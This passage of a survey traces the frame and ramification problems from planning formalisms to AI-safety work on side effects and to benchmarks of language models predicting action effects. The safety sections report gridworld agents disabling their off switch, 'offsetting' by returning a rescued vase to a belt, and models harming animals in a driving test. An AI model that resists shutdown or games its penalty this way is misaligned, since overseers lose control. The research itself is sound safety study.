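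With recursive rules for derived predicates, even deciding whether a one-step plan exists can take exponential time, because the rules can encode a long computation. Without derived predicates, polynomial memory is enough to decide whether there is a plan of polynomial length. A translation that removed derived predicates and kept both the description and the plans short would therefore turn the first problem into the second. The proof uses rules with variables. For descriptions without variables, a translation can keep the growth in plan length polynomial.

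Thiébaux and colleagues also wrote a translation that keeps the description small and lengthens the plans. It adds extra actions that compute the derived facts one round at a time. They then compared two versions of FF: one that handled the rules itself and one that received the translated problems. One test was to restore power in an electrical network with faulty lines by opening and closing switches. Which lines have power depends recursively on the positions of the switches. The results for four of the networks were:

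| Network | Lines | Time with derived predicates | Time after translation | Plan length with derived predicates | Plan length after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 5 | 0.02 s | 0.08 s | 5 | 36 |
| small-rural | 7 | 0.06 s | 0.41 s | 6 | 44 |
| simplified-rural | 11 | 0.68 s | 7.81 s | 6 | 44 |
| rural | 26 | 9.67 s | 469.11 s | 6 | 76 |

In the largest network, translation made FF almost 50 times slower. The extra 70 steps only compute derived facts, so someone carrying out the plan could skip them, but the planner still has to find them.

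Translation made planning harder even without recursion. In tests on finding errors in communication protocols, plans grew only slightly, but running times rose considerably. In one version of the blocks world, FF could no longer solve problems with more than four blocks once the non-recursive predicates were replaced with their definitions. The formulas were short as written, but FF expands them for every combination of objects before it starts searching.

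These tests cover one planner and a few translations, so a better translation might narrow the gap. The researchers looked for one while preparing a pure STRIPS version of the power problem for the 2004 competition. They tried about 20 combinations of methods, and each produced either descriptions too large to store or plans too long for any general-purpose planner to find.

### Compiling causal rules in advance

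Lin's 2003 system computes indirect effects before planning begins. It takes direct effects and causal rules as input and produces a complete list of effects for each action. An ordinary planner can then use these lists without the rules.

One of Lin's examples is a version of the monkey-and-bananas problem with three locations. Its rules include that if the monkey has the banana, the banana is wherever the monkey is, and that nothing is in two places. When the monkey goes from location 2 to location 1, the only direct effect is the monkey's new position. For every fact, the system writes an equation that relates the states before and after the action. The equation for the banana being at location 1 is:

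```
after(at(banana,1))  ≡  ( after(hasbanana) ∧ after(at(monkey,1)) )
                        ∨ ( before(at(banana,1)) ∧ ¬after(at(banana,2))

∧ ¬after(at(banana,3)) )
```

This has the form of a successor state axiom, except that the right side still mentions the state after the action. The system therefore solves all the equations together until only the state before is left:

```
after(at(banana,1))  ≡  before(hasbanana) ∨ before(at(banana,1))
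```

This corresponds to a conditional effect in which the action adds that the banana is at location 1 if the monkey has the banana. The system derives similar effects for the knife and the glass. But in the version in McDermott's library of PDDL problems, the action changed only the monkey's position. If the monkey picked up the banana and walked away, the banana stayed where it was in the model, like the vase on the box, so a planner could never get the banana from location 1 to location 2.

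Unlike a derived predicate, the banana's position can persist after the monkey puts it down, and other actions can set it directly. The system's main limitation is that it is propositional, so it needs a finite list of objects and separate equations for every combination of action and objects. The monkey problem has 27 such actions and 26 facts, and took 8 seconds on a computer of the time. About 90% of that time went into working out conditional effects, which can take exponential time in the worst case with the known methods.

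If someone adds a fourth location, the system has to run again, unless a person can generalise its output by replacing object names with parameters. Lin found that this often works, and proved that it does for two restricted classes of descriptions.

### Changes that continue after the action

None of these methods covers a change that goes on after the action is over. If a robot opens a tap above a sink, the water keeps rising while the robot does something else. PDDL+, an extension of PDDL by Maria Fox and Derek Long, has processes and events for such cases:

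```
(:process filling
    :parameters (?s)
    :precondition (tap-open ?s)
    :effect (increase (level ?s) (* #t 2)))

(:event overflow
    :parameters (?s)
    :precondition (and (>= (level ?s) 30) (floor-dry))
    :effect (not (floor-dry)))
```

A process changes a quantity continuously for as long as its condition holds. Here the level rises by 2 litres per minute, and #t stands for the passing of time. An event happens as soon as its condition becomes true. If the sink is empty when the robot opens the tap, the floor gets wet after 15 minutes. The planner does not choose processes or events, so it can keep the floor dry only by planning to close the tap in time. The event requires the floor to be dry, which stops it from repeating endlessly.

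An event can also change a fact that actions set directly. In Lin's suitcase example, an event could open the suitcase whenever it is closed and both latches are up, and the suitcase would then stay open when a latch goes down. The example of two switches joined by a spring still needs a record of which switch has just moved, as in Thielscher's method, and the domain's author would have to add a fact to store it.

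### Which planners support this now

Fast Downward is the most important planner to check because, according to Planning.wiki's *The Fast Downward Planning System*, nearly 70% of modern planning systems build on it, and very few of them change how it reads its input. Its documentation lists support for conditional effects and derived predicates, though not with every heuristic. The planner does not support planning with numbers or time, so problems with processes and events need a different planner.

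The gaps in heuristic support matter most when a user wants the shortest possible plan. Finding one efficiently requires an informative heuristic that never overestimates the remaining distance, and Borgwardt and colleagues report that none of Fast Downward's heuristics of this kind support derived predicates. Ivankovic and Haslum had already adapted several such heuristics to axioms in *Optimal Planning with Axioms* (2015). They also found that axioms can make problems easier, because the planner no longer has to consider indirect effects as separate choices.

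When any plan will do, performance depends heavily on how the heuristic treats derived facts that must be false. Borgwardt and colleagues ran Fast Downward on 159 problems produced by their translation. With its standard treatment, which works out in detail how such facts can become false, the planner solved only 58. A cruder version, which assumes that any derived fact can become false without any action, solved 149. An unguided search solved 115. After the researchers rewrote the conditions in a simpler form, the standard version solved 154. Their translation relies unusually heavily on derived predicates, so the difference may be smaller on hand-written descriptions.

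*Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) reports that many other planners still lack derived predicates because these predicates are complex and take extra work to implement. The paper presents a program that monitors the execution of plans. Like Shakey's PLANEX, it checks only the facts that the rest of the plan needs, but it traces derived facts back to the basic facts that support them. This reduced the number of basic variables to monitor by up to 70%. In several domains, the program recovered from unexpected changes more than half the time.

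If a robot's planner uses derived predicates, the software that carries out its plans must support them too. *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) describes a system that uses Fast Downward because it handles derived predicates. PlanSys2, which carries out the plans, did not handle them, so the developers had to change how it checks preconditions and applies effects, and add a way to recompute derived facts quickly while the robot is working.

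## Since 1994: side effects as a safety problem

A planner with derived predicates or causal laws can predict that a vase will move with the box it stands on. Suppose it also correctly predicts that pushing the box to b will break the vase, because a low shelf on the way will knock it off. If the goal is only to have the box at b, the planner will still accept the push, because the predicted final state satisfies the goal.

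A plan can therefore cause an unwanted change in two ways. The change may be unpredicted, because the model omits it, or unvalued, because the planner predicts it but has no reason to avoid it. STRIPS assumes that a vase stays as it is if the operator's lists don't mention it, and accepts any outcome for the vase if the goal doesn't mention it. Complete lists, constraints and causal laws improve the predictions, but they don't give the planner a reason to avoid unvalued effects.

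In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) study systems that act on incomplete models, which they consider inevitable in practice. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a fixed objective that fails to capture what people want. They prove that under certain conditions, pursuing this objective leads to catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. The danger then comes from the system's competence, so better predictions alone would not remove it. In AI safety, "side effect" covers both cases because it means any change that the task did not call for.

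### Weld and Etzioni's constraints

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) brought the problem into planning. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. Their main example is a "softbot", or software robot, that a user tells to reduce disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

They proposed two kinds of standing instruction. The stricter one, dont-disturb, applies throughout a plan and takes priority over the user's orders. This one protects files that are not on a backup tape:

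```
dont-disturb( written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

For every f, if the formula in brackets is true at the start, it must still be true after each action. The softbot only has to avoid creating new violations, so it doesn't have to recover a file that was already gone when it started. Such constraints can never conflict with one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

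Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex. It first works out when this would violate the constraint, which is when paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four options:

- **Disavow:** accept the effect if it was already true at the start. This doesn't apply, because paper.tex exists.
- **Confront:** if the effect is conditional, make sure that its condition is false. This doesn't apply either, because deletion always removes the file.
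- **Evade:** prevent the violation by other means, here by copying the file to tape first.
- **Refuse:** leave out the action and look for another way to free up space.

The other instruction, restore, applies only to the final state, and the user's goal overrides it if the two conflict. For example, restore(compressed(f)) tells the softbot to recompress any files it had to uncompress. The planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. It can choose an action that makes a permanent mess when another action would have achieved the goal without one. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they examined, and they pointed out that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

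The method deals only with effects that the planner can predict but places no value on. Weld and Etzioni wrote that they had sidestepped the ramification problem by banning general rules and requiring each action's description to list every change. If the description of deleting a folder omits the files inside, the planner will find no violation and will delete the files along with the folder.

Someone also has to write a constraint for everything worth protecting, so a vase that nobody has mentioned is unprotected. This is still true of more recent versions. Steinmetz and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, developed faster ways to find plans that keep a given formula false throughout. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) extends PDDL with a fluent that counts the dangers a plan has triggered, and a plan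 fails if the count is above zero.

### Inertia for preferences

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed side effects as one of five research problems for machine learning. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every disruption. They argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else.

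*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mentions the frame problem only in a footnote, as intuitively related to the problem of avoiding side effects. Several later papers on side effects also cite McCarthy and Hayes, including *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021).

The side-effects problem resembles the frame problem of 1969, except that the difficulty is to state everything that should stay the same rather than everything that does. The usual remedy is also similar. Inertia is a default about what happens, and Amodei and colleagues suggested a default about what people want, penalising any change to the environment unless the task requires it. They thought side effects would be harmful on average, because people have often already arranged their surroundings to suit them. But their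 default is harder to check than inertia, because an observer can see whether the vase moved but not whether anyone minds.

### Pushing a box into a corner

Most of the research that followed used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of small test environments built at DeepMind, one of them for side effects. In it, the agent has to reach a goal square on a grid, but a box is in the way, which the agent can push but not pull. Pushing the box down clears the shortest path but leaves it stuck in a corner for good. Pushing it to the right takes longer, but the agent can still move the box back.

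The agent receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. A second score, which the agent never sees, also subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives the totals:

| | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box down into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box to the right | 43 | 43 |

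Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. More training would not have helped, since pushing the box into the corner earns 2 more points. The researchers had expected this failure because neither algorithm can account for a preference missing from the reward. They wanted a general heuristic against side effects, and thought that lists of explicit constraints, like Weld and Etzioni's, were laborious and brittle.

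### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the design of a penalty into two choices: a baseline state to compare with, and a measure d of how far the current state deviates from it. If r is the task reward, the agent receives at each step:

```
r  −  β · d(current state; baseline state)
```

β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent will not break a vase to save a few steps but will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

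One simple measure, how hard it is for the agent to return to the baseline state, fails in the box environment. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back only by going around to the other side, so it ends up on the wrong side of the box and can never restore the starting state exactly. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent can no longer reach. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y in any number of steps, and 0 if it cannot. If S is the set of all states, the measure is:

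```
d(current; baseline)  =  (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0 )
                                   over every state y in S
```

For example, suppose a robot can be in two places and a vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. The robot can still reach all four if it does nothing, and also if it goes around the vase, so the penalty for going around is 0. If it breaks the vase, it loses the two states with an intact vase, so d is 2/4 = 0.5. If going around takes two extra steps at 1 point each, any β above 4 makes the detour worthwhile, provided that the robot receives the penalty only once.

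With two vases there are eight states. Relative reachability gives 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both, whereas the simple measure gives the maximum of 1 in either case. Krakovna and colleagues had objected that the simple measure treats one broken vase the same as a hundred. Relative reachability only partly solves this, because k broken vases give 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so breaking a hundred instead of ten adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback.

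In the experiments, the researchers scaled performance so that pushing the box into the corner scored 0 and the safe route scored 1. Agents with no penalty or with the simple measure scored 0, while the agent using relative reachability scored close to 1. But the researchers chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on the hidden score, which the designer of a real system wouldn't have.

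### Sushi and conveyor belts

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. The starting state is the obvious baseline, but the world also changes without the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person, and eating the sushi cannot be undone. Agents using relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it. Amodei and colleagues had predicted such interference.

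Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person then eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another environment, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so as long as it is intact, the world differs from the baseline and the agent keeps receiving a penalty. Some agents collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which the researchers call offsetting.

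The third choice, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it gets the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, putting a vase *on* a belt changes little at first, and by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is already part of the baseline. The method therefore has to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing further, from both the actual state and the baseline.

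Stepwise inaction worked in all three environments, but Krakovna and colleagues described a case where it would fail. An agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing at any moment. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling it while driving. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

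### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million states and a trillion pairs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method that avoids this, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It measures how an action affects the agent's ability to do well at a number of other tasks, each with its own auxiliary reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could go on to collect in auxiliary task i after doing a in s, with later rewards counting for less. R is the reward for the actual task:

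```
penalty(s, a)  =  Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |
scale(s)       =  Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)
R_AUP(s, a)    =  R(s, a)  −  λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)
```

Here is a case with three auxiliary tasks and invented values:

| Auxiliary task | Do nothing | Step around the vase | Walk into the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Reach the window | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Cross the room | 2 | 2 | 4 |
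| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Penalty divided by scale (20) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

With λ at 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.03 for stepping around the vase and about 0.34 for walking into it. The room is easier to cross without the vase, and this also adds to the penalty because AUP counts gains as well as losses.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent could gain ability by disabling its off switch. An agent that has been switched off can't do well at any task, so disabling the switch increases its abilities compared with doing nothing, and a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage this. The drawback, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged, is that the agent is also penalized for improvements that people might want.

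Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent should reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. It should also leave a rescued vase off the belt, and not stop a pallet on its way to a person. Some of the results were:

| | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
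| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, full version | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The agent without a penalty passes the last two tests, so the penalties cause the failures there. In this comparison, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests too if it used their design choices, so the table does not show that auxiliary rewards are a better measure than reachability.

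More surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards were random. The agents normally had 30 of them, but five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues concluded that an agent's abilities at different tasks tend to rise and fall together, so preserving some of them usually preserves the ability to do what the designer really wanted.

λ must be chosen carefully, because an agent with λ above 1 never completes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. The full version also had a perfect model of the environment and used it to plan nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch, because the harm from doing so came too late for the agent to take into account. These penalties address unvalued effects, but they still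 depend on good predictions.

### Side effects in STRIPS

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues brought the subject back to planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). They thought planning researchers had overlooked it because people usually write a planning domain for a specific task and leave out the fluents that would represent side effects. If a domain has no fluent for a broken vase, nobody can use it to express a preference about one. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become a serious problem for symbolic planners, because planners that learn their models from data may have much larger vocabularies and could then predict many side effects that their goals do not mention.

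Klassen and colleagues define a fluent side effect as a fluent whose truth value differs between the initial and final states although the goal did not specify the change. A fluent-preserving plan achieves the goal with as few of these side effects as possible.

An ordinary planner can find such a plan if a program first rewrites the problem. The program adds an action that marks the end of the real plan, followed by a bookkeeping step for each fluent outside the goal. The step has a cost of 0 if the fluent has its original value and 1 if it has changed. The planner must complete every bookkeeping step, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest side effects.

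Counting fluents doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck that has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon wants to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither animal can cross the oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. They therefore also defined goal side effects, which occur when a plan makes it impossible for another agent to achieve a goal that it could have achieved before. Policy side effects occur when the plan prevents the other agent from achieving the goal in the way it intended. The results for the truck were:

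| Type of plan | Fluents changed | Animals' plans blocked | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Fewest fluents changed | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Fewest plans blocked | | 1 | | 6.5 s |
| Fewest goals blocked | | | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimising the number of changed fluents kept four fluents from changing but did not help the animals. In another test domain, the same strategy reduced the number of blocked goals from two to none, so whether it helps depends on the domain.

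Considering other agents also answers an objection to AUP and relative reachability, which preserve only the acting agent's abilities. In an example by Klassen and colleagues, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf that it can still reach but shorter agents cannot. However, someone has to give the planner a list of goals that the other agents might have. The method also assumes that the others act only after the robot has finished, and it looks just one goal ahead. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals might do more damage to goals that are not on the list.

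### The choice of variables

Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing. Impact penalties are therefore subject to Fodor's point about inertia, that whether "most things stay the same" depends on the choice of predicates.

The box and the vase show how much the vocabulary can matter. The goal is to have BOX2 at b, and the robot can either push the box with the vase on it or first put the vase on the floor at c. Suppose the only fluents are ATR, AT and ON. If the robot pushes straight away, five of them change outside the goal: the robot is no longer at c and is now at b, the box is no longer at c, and the vase is no longer at c and is now at b. If it unloads the vase first, only four change, because the vase stays at c but is no longer on the box. Other descriptions give different counts:

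| Description | Push straight away | Unload first |
|---|---|---|
| ATR, AT and ON | 5 | 4 |
| the same, plus "the vase is on the floor" | 5 | 5 |
| the same, plus "the box is clear" | 5 | 6 |
| ATR, AT and ON, but push omits the vase | 3 | 4 |

Adding two true and apparently harmless fluents reverses the planner's choice, although nothing in the room is different. In the last row, the planner chooses to push straight away because its model does not predict that the vase will move, and the penalty can only count changes that the model predicts.

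Weights could correct for this. Klassen and colleagues suggest, for example, that a broken vase could count for more than other changes. But someone has to decide which fluents matter, as with Weld and Etzioni's constraints. AUP does not count fluents, and its success with random auxiliary rewards suggests that it depends less on careful choices about what matters. Even so, those rewards were defined over the states of a small grid, and someone had already decided what the states would include.

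It is also unclear what such penalties are supposed to optimise. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), observes that researchers had not agreed on a formal statement of the problem. It proposes one in which the agent has to act before it learns what its designer wants. A good penalty then keeps the agent able to do well once it finds out. This explains why irreversible changes matter so much, and it makes the penalty a substitute for information the agent doesn't have yet.

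### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the gridworlds as tests. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) includes the box and a vase on a conveyor belt among its environments. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* describes the layout and mechanics to an agent but leaves it to discover from experience what is dangerous. It also poses the same problems in settings such as a database migration.

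Several recent projects apply penalties to language-model agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace AUP's auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. They adjust λ after each observed success or failure to keep the failure rate near a chosen target. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard called POLAR that blocks an agent's tool calls that would be hard to reverse. This check is simple and related to reachability, but it needs no list of states.

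*HarvestBench* (2026) tests directly for unvalued effects. A model is shown an animal in its path and can avoid killing it by using extra fuel, but the task doesn't mention animals. All the models tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Failure to predict the collision is an unlikely explanation, because the model has information about both the animal and the fuel needed to avoid it.

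*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) shows that a penalty for harmful favours can also make agents less willing to help. In its experiments, one agent asks another for a favour that may harm an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of what the paper calls trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%, and the agents asking for help succeeded correspondingly less often. This is the old problem of penalising wanted changes, though here the loss of help was much smaller than the reduction in harm.

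The same researchers also tried automatic feedback about errors that earlier actions had caused elsewhere. In one version, the feedback identified the code that had broken the tests. Their results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. If so, part of the harm came from effects the agents had not foreseen, and a penalty was not the only way to reduce it.

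## Since 2022: how well language models predict the effects of actions

An agent can deliberately avoid a side effect only if it can predict that effect. A planner's predictions come from lists or rules that anyone can inspect, but most new agents run on language models, which have no add or delete lists. If a model reads that a robot pushed a box and then answers a question about the room, it generates the answer from the text and from patterns it learned in training. It may predict, without being told, that a vase on the box moves too, but it may also wrongly predict that a vase on the floor moves. No theorem like Lifschitz's guarantees that its predictions are correct, so researchers have to test them.

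### Turning on a tap

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested whether GPT-4 could replace the program behind a text game. They recorded 76,369 state changes and non-changes from 31 small games about everyday science, and used a sample of 2,954. GPT-4 received the full state of the game and an action, and had to produce the next state.

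They scored two kinds of change separately. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the action changes one fact, which is that the tap is now on. The environment then makes a further change by filling the cup. With rules written by a human expert, GPT-4's accuracy was:

| | Writes out the whole next state | Writes only the changes |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes something | 77.1% | 68.4% |
| The action changes nothing | 77.5% | 90.2% |
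| The environment changes something | 38.6% | 22.2% |
| The environment changes nothing | 73.8% | 92.3% |

GPT-4 made a mistake in more than a fifth of the cases where the action changed nothing and the model only had to copy the state. When it listed only the changes, as STRIPS operators do, it made fewer than half as many of these errors but got more of the real changes wrong.

Changes made by the environment were much harder to predict. These include indirect effects, such as the water in the cup, but also processes that run whatever the player does. The best score for them in any condition was 49.7%, and the best without rules was 24.4%. When GPT-4 had to predict both kinds of change in one step, it tended to focus on the action and missed environmental changes that it had predicted correctly on their own.

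The best score for predicting a complete step in which something changed was 59.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that at that rate, a simulation has less than a 1% chance of being correct after ten steps. Four of the researchers took the test on a sample from five games that were especially hard for GPT-4. They averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

### Indirect effects in a world of blocks

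Earlier benchmarks, such as PlanBench and TRAC, tested planning and the tracking of states but not constraints that produce indirect effects. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, added such constraints to standard planning domains. They translated eight domains from the International Planning Competition into English and used a solver to work out the correct answers after 1, 10 or 19 actions. The blocks domain received a chain of dependent facts:

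```
clear       if nothing is on the block and the hand is not holding it
stable      if the block is clear and on the table
paintable   if the block is stable and the hand is empty
on display  if the block is paintable and nothing is on it
```

Suppose block 3 is on block 7, while block 2 stands alone on the table. The hand is empty, so block 2 is paintable and on display. When the hand lifts block 3, block 7 becomes clear, and block 2 is no longer paintable or on display, although nothing has touched it.

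The results depended heavily on the form of the question:

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers, all lengths | 0% | 18.4% |
| True or false, 1 action | 81% | 86% |
| True or false, 10 actions | 57% | 79% |
| True or false, 19 actions | 57% | 71% |

Without the added constraints, GPT-4o had answered between 67% and 88% of the corresponding free-answer questions correctly. With them, it answered none correctly, though a free answer counts as wrong if it omits any relevant fact. GPT-4o often left out the dependent facts, even though the description explained them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it had seen the original domains in training and was recalling their effects. o1-preview identified most of the dependent facts but had trouble with negated ones.

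The samples were also tiny. The reported averages imply that o1-preview got 7 of 38 free answers right, and that each true-or-false figure is based on 14 to 21 questions. The models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

In the larger test without added constraints, accuracy on facts that no action can change, such as which locations are connected, fell as the sequences grew longer, while accuracy on facts that actions change directly held steady. STRIPS does not have this problem. Handa and colleagues think that models overlook the permanent facts in a long text because no action mentions them. Models can also make the opposite mistake and keep an outdated fact. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that earlier information disrupts models' recall of newer updates much more than it disrupts people's.

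Training on questions from the same eight domains greatly improved a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which then outscored GPT-4o by 4.2 percentage points. This does not show that it would do as well in other domains.

### Updating the state one action at a time

One remedy is to have the model keep an explicit state. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, split each problem into three stages, all carried out by a language model:

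1. Extract the initial state, the list of actions and the question.
2. For each action, check its preconditions and write out the resulting state of every object. Each action gets a separate call to the model, which includes the current state and a description of the domain.
3. Compare the question with the final state.

Each step begins with a complete description of one state, as in STRIPS, but a language model rather than a fixed procedure produces the next description.

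Wu and Liu tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on three benchmarks, and the gains were often large. In one transport domain from *ActionReasoningBench*, accuracy on the effects of actions rose from 45.5% to 91.3% for GPT-4o and from 52.2% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek-V3 reached 91.3% with only two worked examples in the prompt, so separate calls were not always the main source of improvement.

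The method sometimes made results worse. GPT-4o-mini did worse with it in several domains. In a domain where a robot visits locations on a map, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the whole state fell from 80% to 53.3%. Wu and Liu suggest that that domain's long list of connections between locations made it harder to find the relevant facts. The model also has to write out the state after every action, so it can make a copying error at each step.

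They related the typical errors to three old problems:

- **Frame problem:** the model changes facts about objects that the action did not affect, or fails to update those that it did.
- **Ramification problem:** after moving a block to the table, the model records that this block is clear but overlooks the block that was underneath it.
- **Qualification problem:** the model adds preconditions of its own, or does not recognise that the stated ones hold.

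These tests only loosely match the original qualification problem, which was that nobody can list every precondition. In the tests, the description lists them all and the model fails to apply them. Wu and Liu found labelling errors in *ActionReasoningBench* and corrected those they noticed, but they could not check every question, so small differences between scores on it mean little.

### Writing rules for a solver

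In *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025), the language model writes a description of the problem in the action language BC+, and a solver works out the consequences and searches for a plan. The model first names the objects, fluents and actions, then states the relevant knowledge in English and translates it into causal laws. It also writes simple test questions, runs them through the solver, and revises the laws if an answer looks wrong.

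The main test used 17 versions of McCarthy's puzzle about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river. In one version, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. LLM+AL and o1-preview, the model it was built on, each solved 7 versions without help. LLM+AL solved its other 10 after people made an average of 3.1 corrections to each description. Of 13 other puzzles, LLM+AL solved 8 without help, and o1-preview alone solved 5.

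The solver alone brought only a modest gain. A clearer advantage was that people could find and fix the mistakes. When Ishay and Lee instead told ChatGPT-4 which parts of its answers were wrong, 50 rounds of correction did not help. Revision based on the solver's output also raised the number of correct programs from 5 to 15 across all 30 puzzles.

Of the 25 faulty or missing rules that remained, 12 were missing. The solver cannot supply missing rules, just as it cannot supply missing hand-written causal laws. If the model omits the rule that a banana moves with the monkey holding it, the solver leaves the banana in its old location when the monkey moves.

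### Tests of models from 2026

Language models increasingly serve as simulators for training and testing other agents. In this role they are text world models, which *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) defines as models that predict how a state would change if an agent took a given action.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) compared 2,170 predictions with the real responses of terminals, websites, phones and other software. The team's own specially trained model scored 58.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. A judging model rated each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, so the scores are not percentages of correct predictions. They also combine direct and indirect effects with things that have little to do with either, such as what a web search would return.

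*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring indirect effects. Eight models, including Qwen-3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Luna, had to predict every change in a simulated world over a period of time, even changes that happened by themselves. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a change or predicts one that does not occur. A prediction counts only if both the fact and its value are right.

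With explicit rules and no feedback along the way, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.72. With only a qualitative description of the rules, they scored between 0.03 and 0.15, but between 0.28 and 0.50 when they only had to predict which rules would apply. The description left out details, so the models had to guess some exact values, and their lowest scores don't show that they understood almost nothing.

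In another part of the test, the models had to keep a world running as a story unfolded. Chen and colleagues checked whether events were causally related in the right way, for instance whether a guard received a card before using it to open a gate. On average, the models satisfied 68% of these causal requirements when they were given the world's objects and rules, and 36% when they were given only a map and had to build the rest.

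Rules can also be hidden from the agent. *World of Workflows* (2026) uses a copy of a business software system with more than 4,000 rules, where a change to one record can set off changes in others. Leading models consistently failed to predict these further changes and broke constraints without any visible sign. They resemble the planner whose model omits the vase. If an agent has no information about a rule, better reasoning can help only by leading it to look for one.

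### The return of explicit lists

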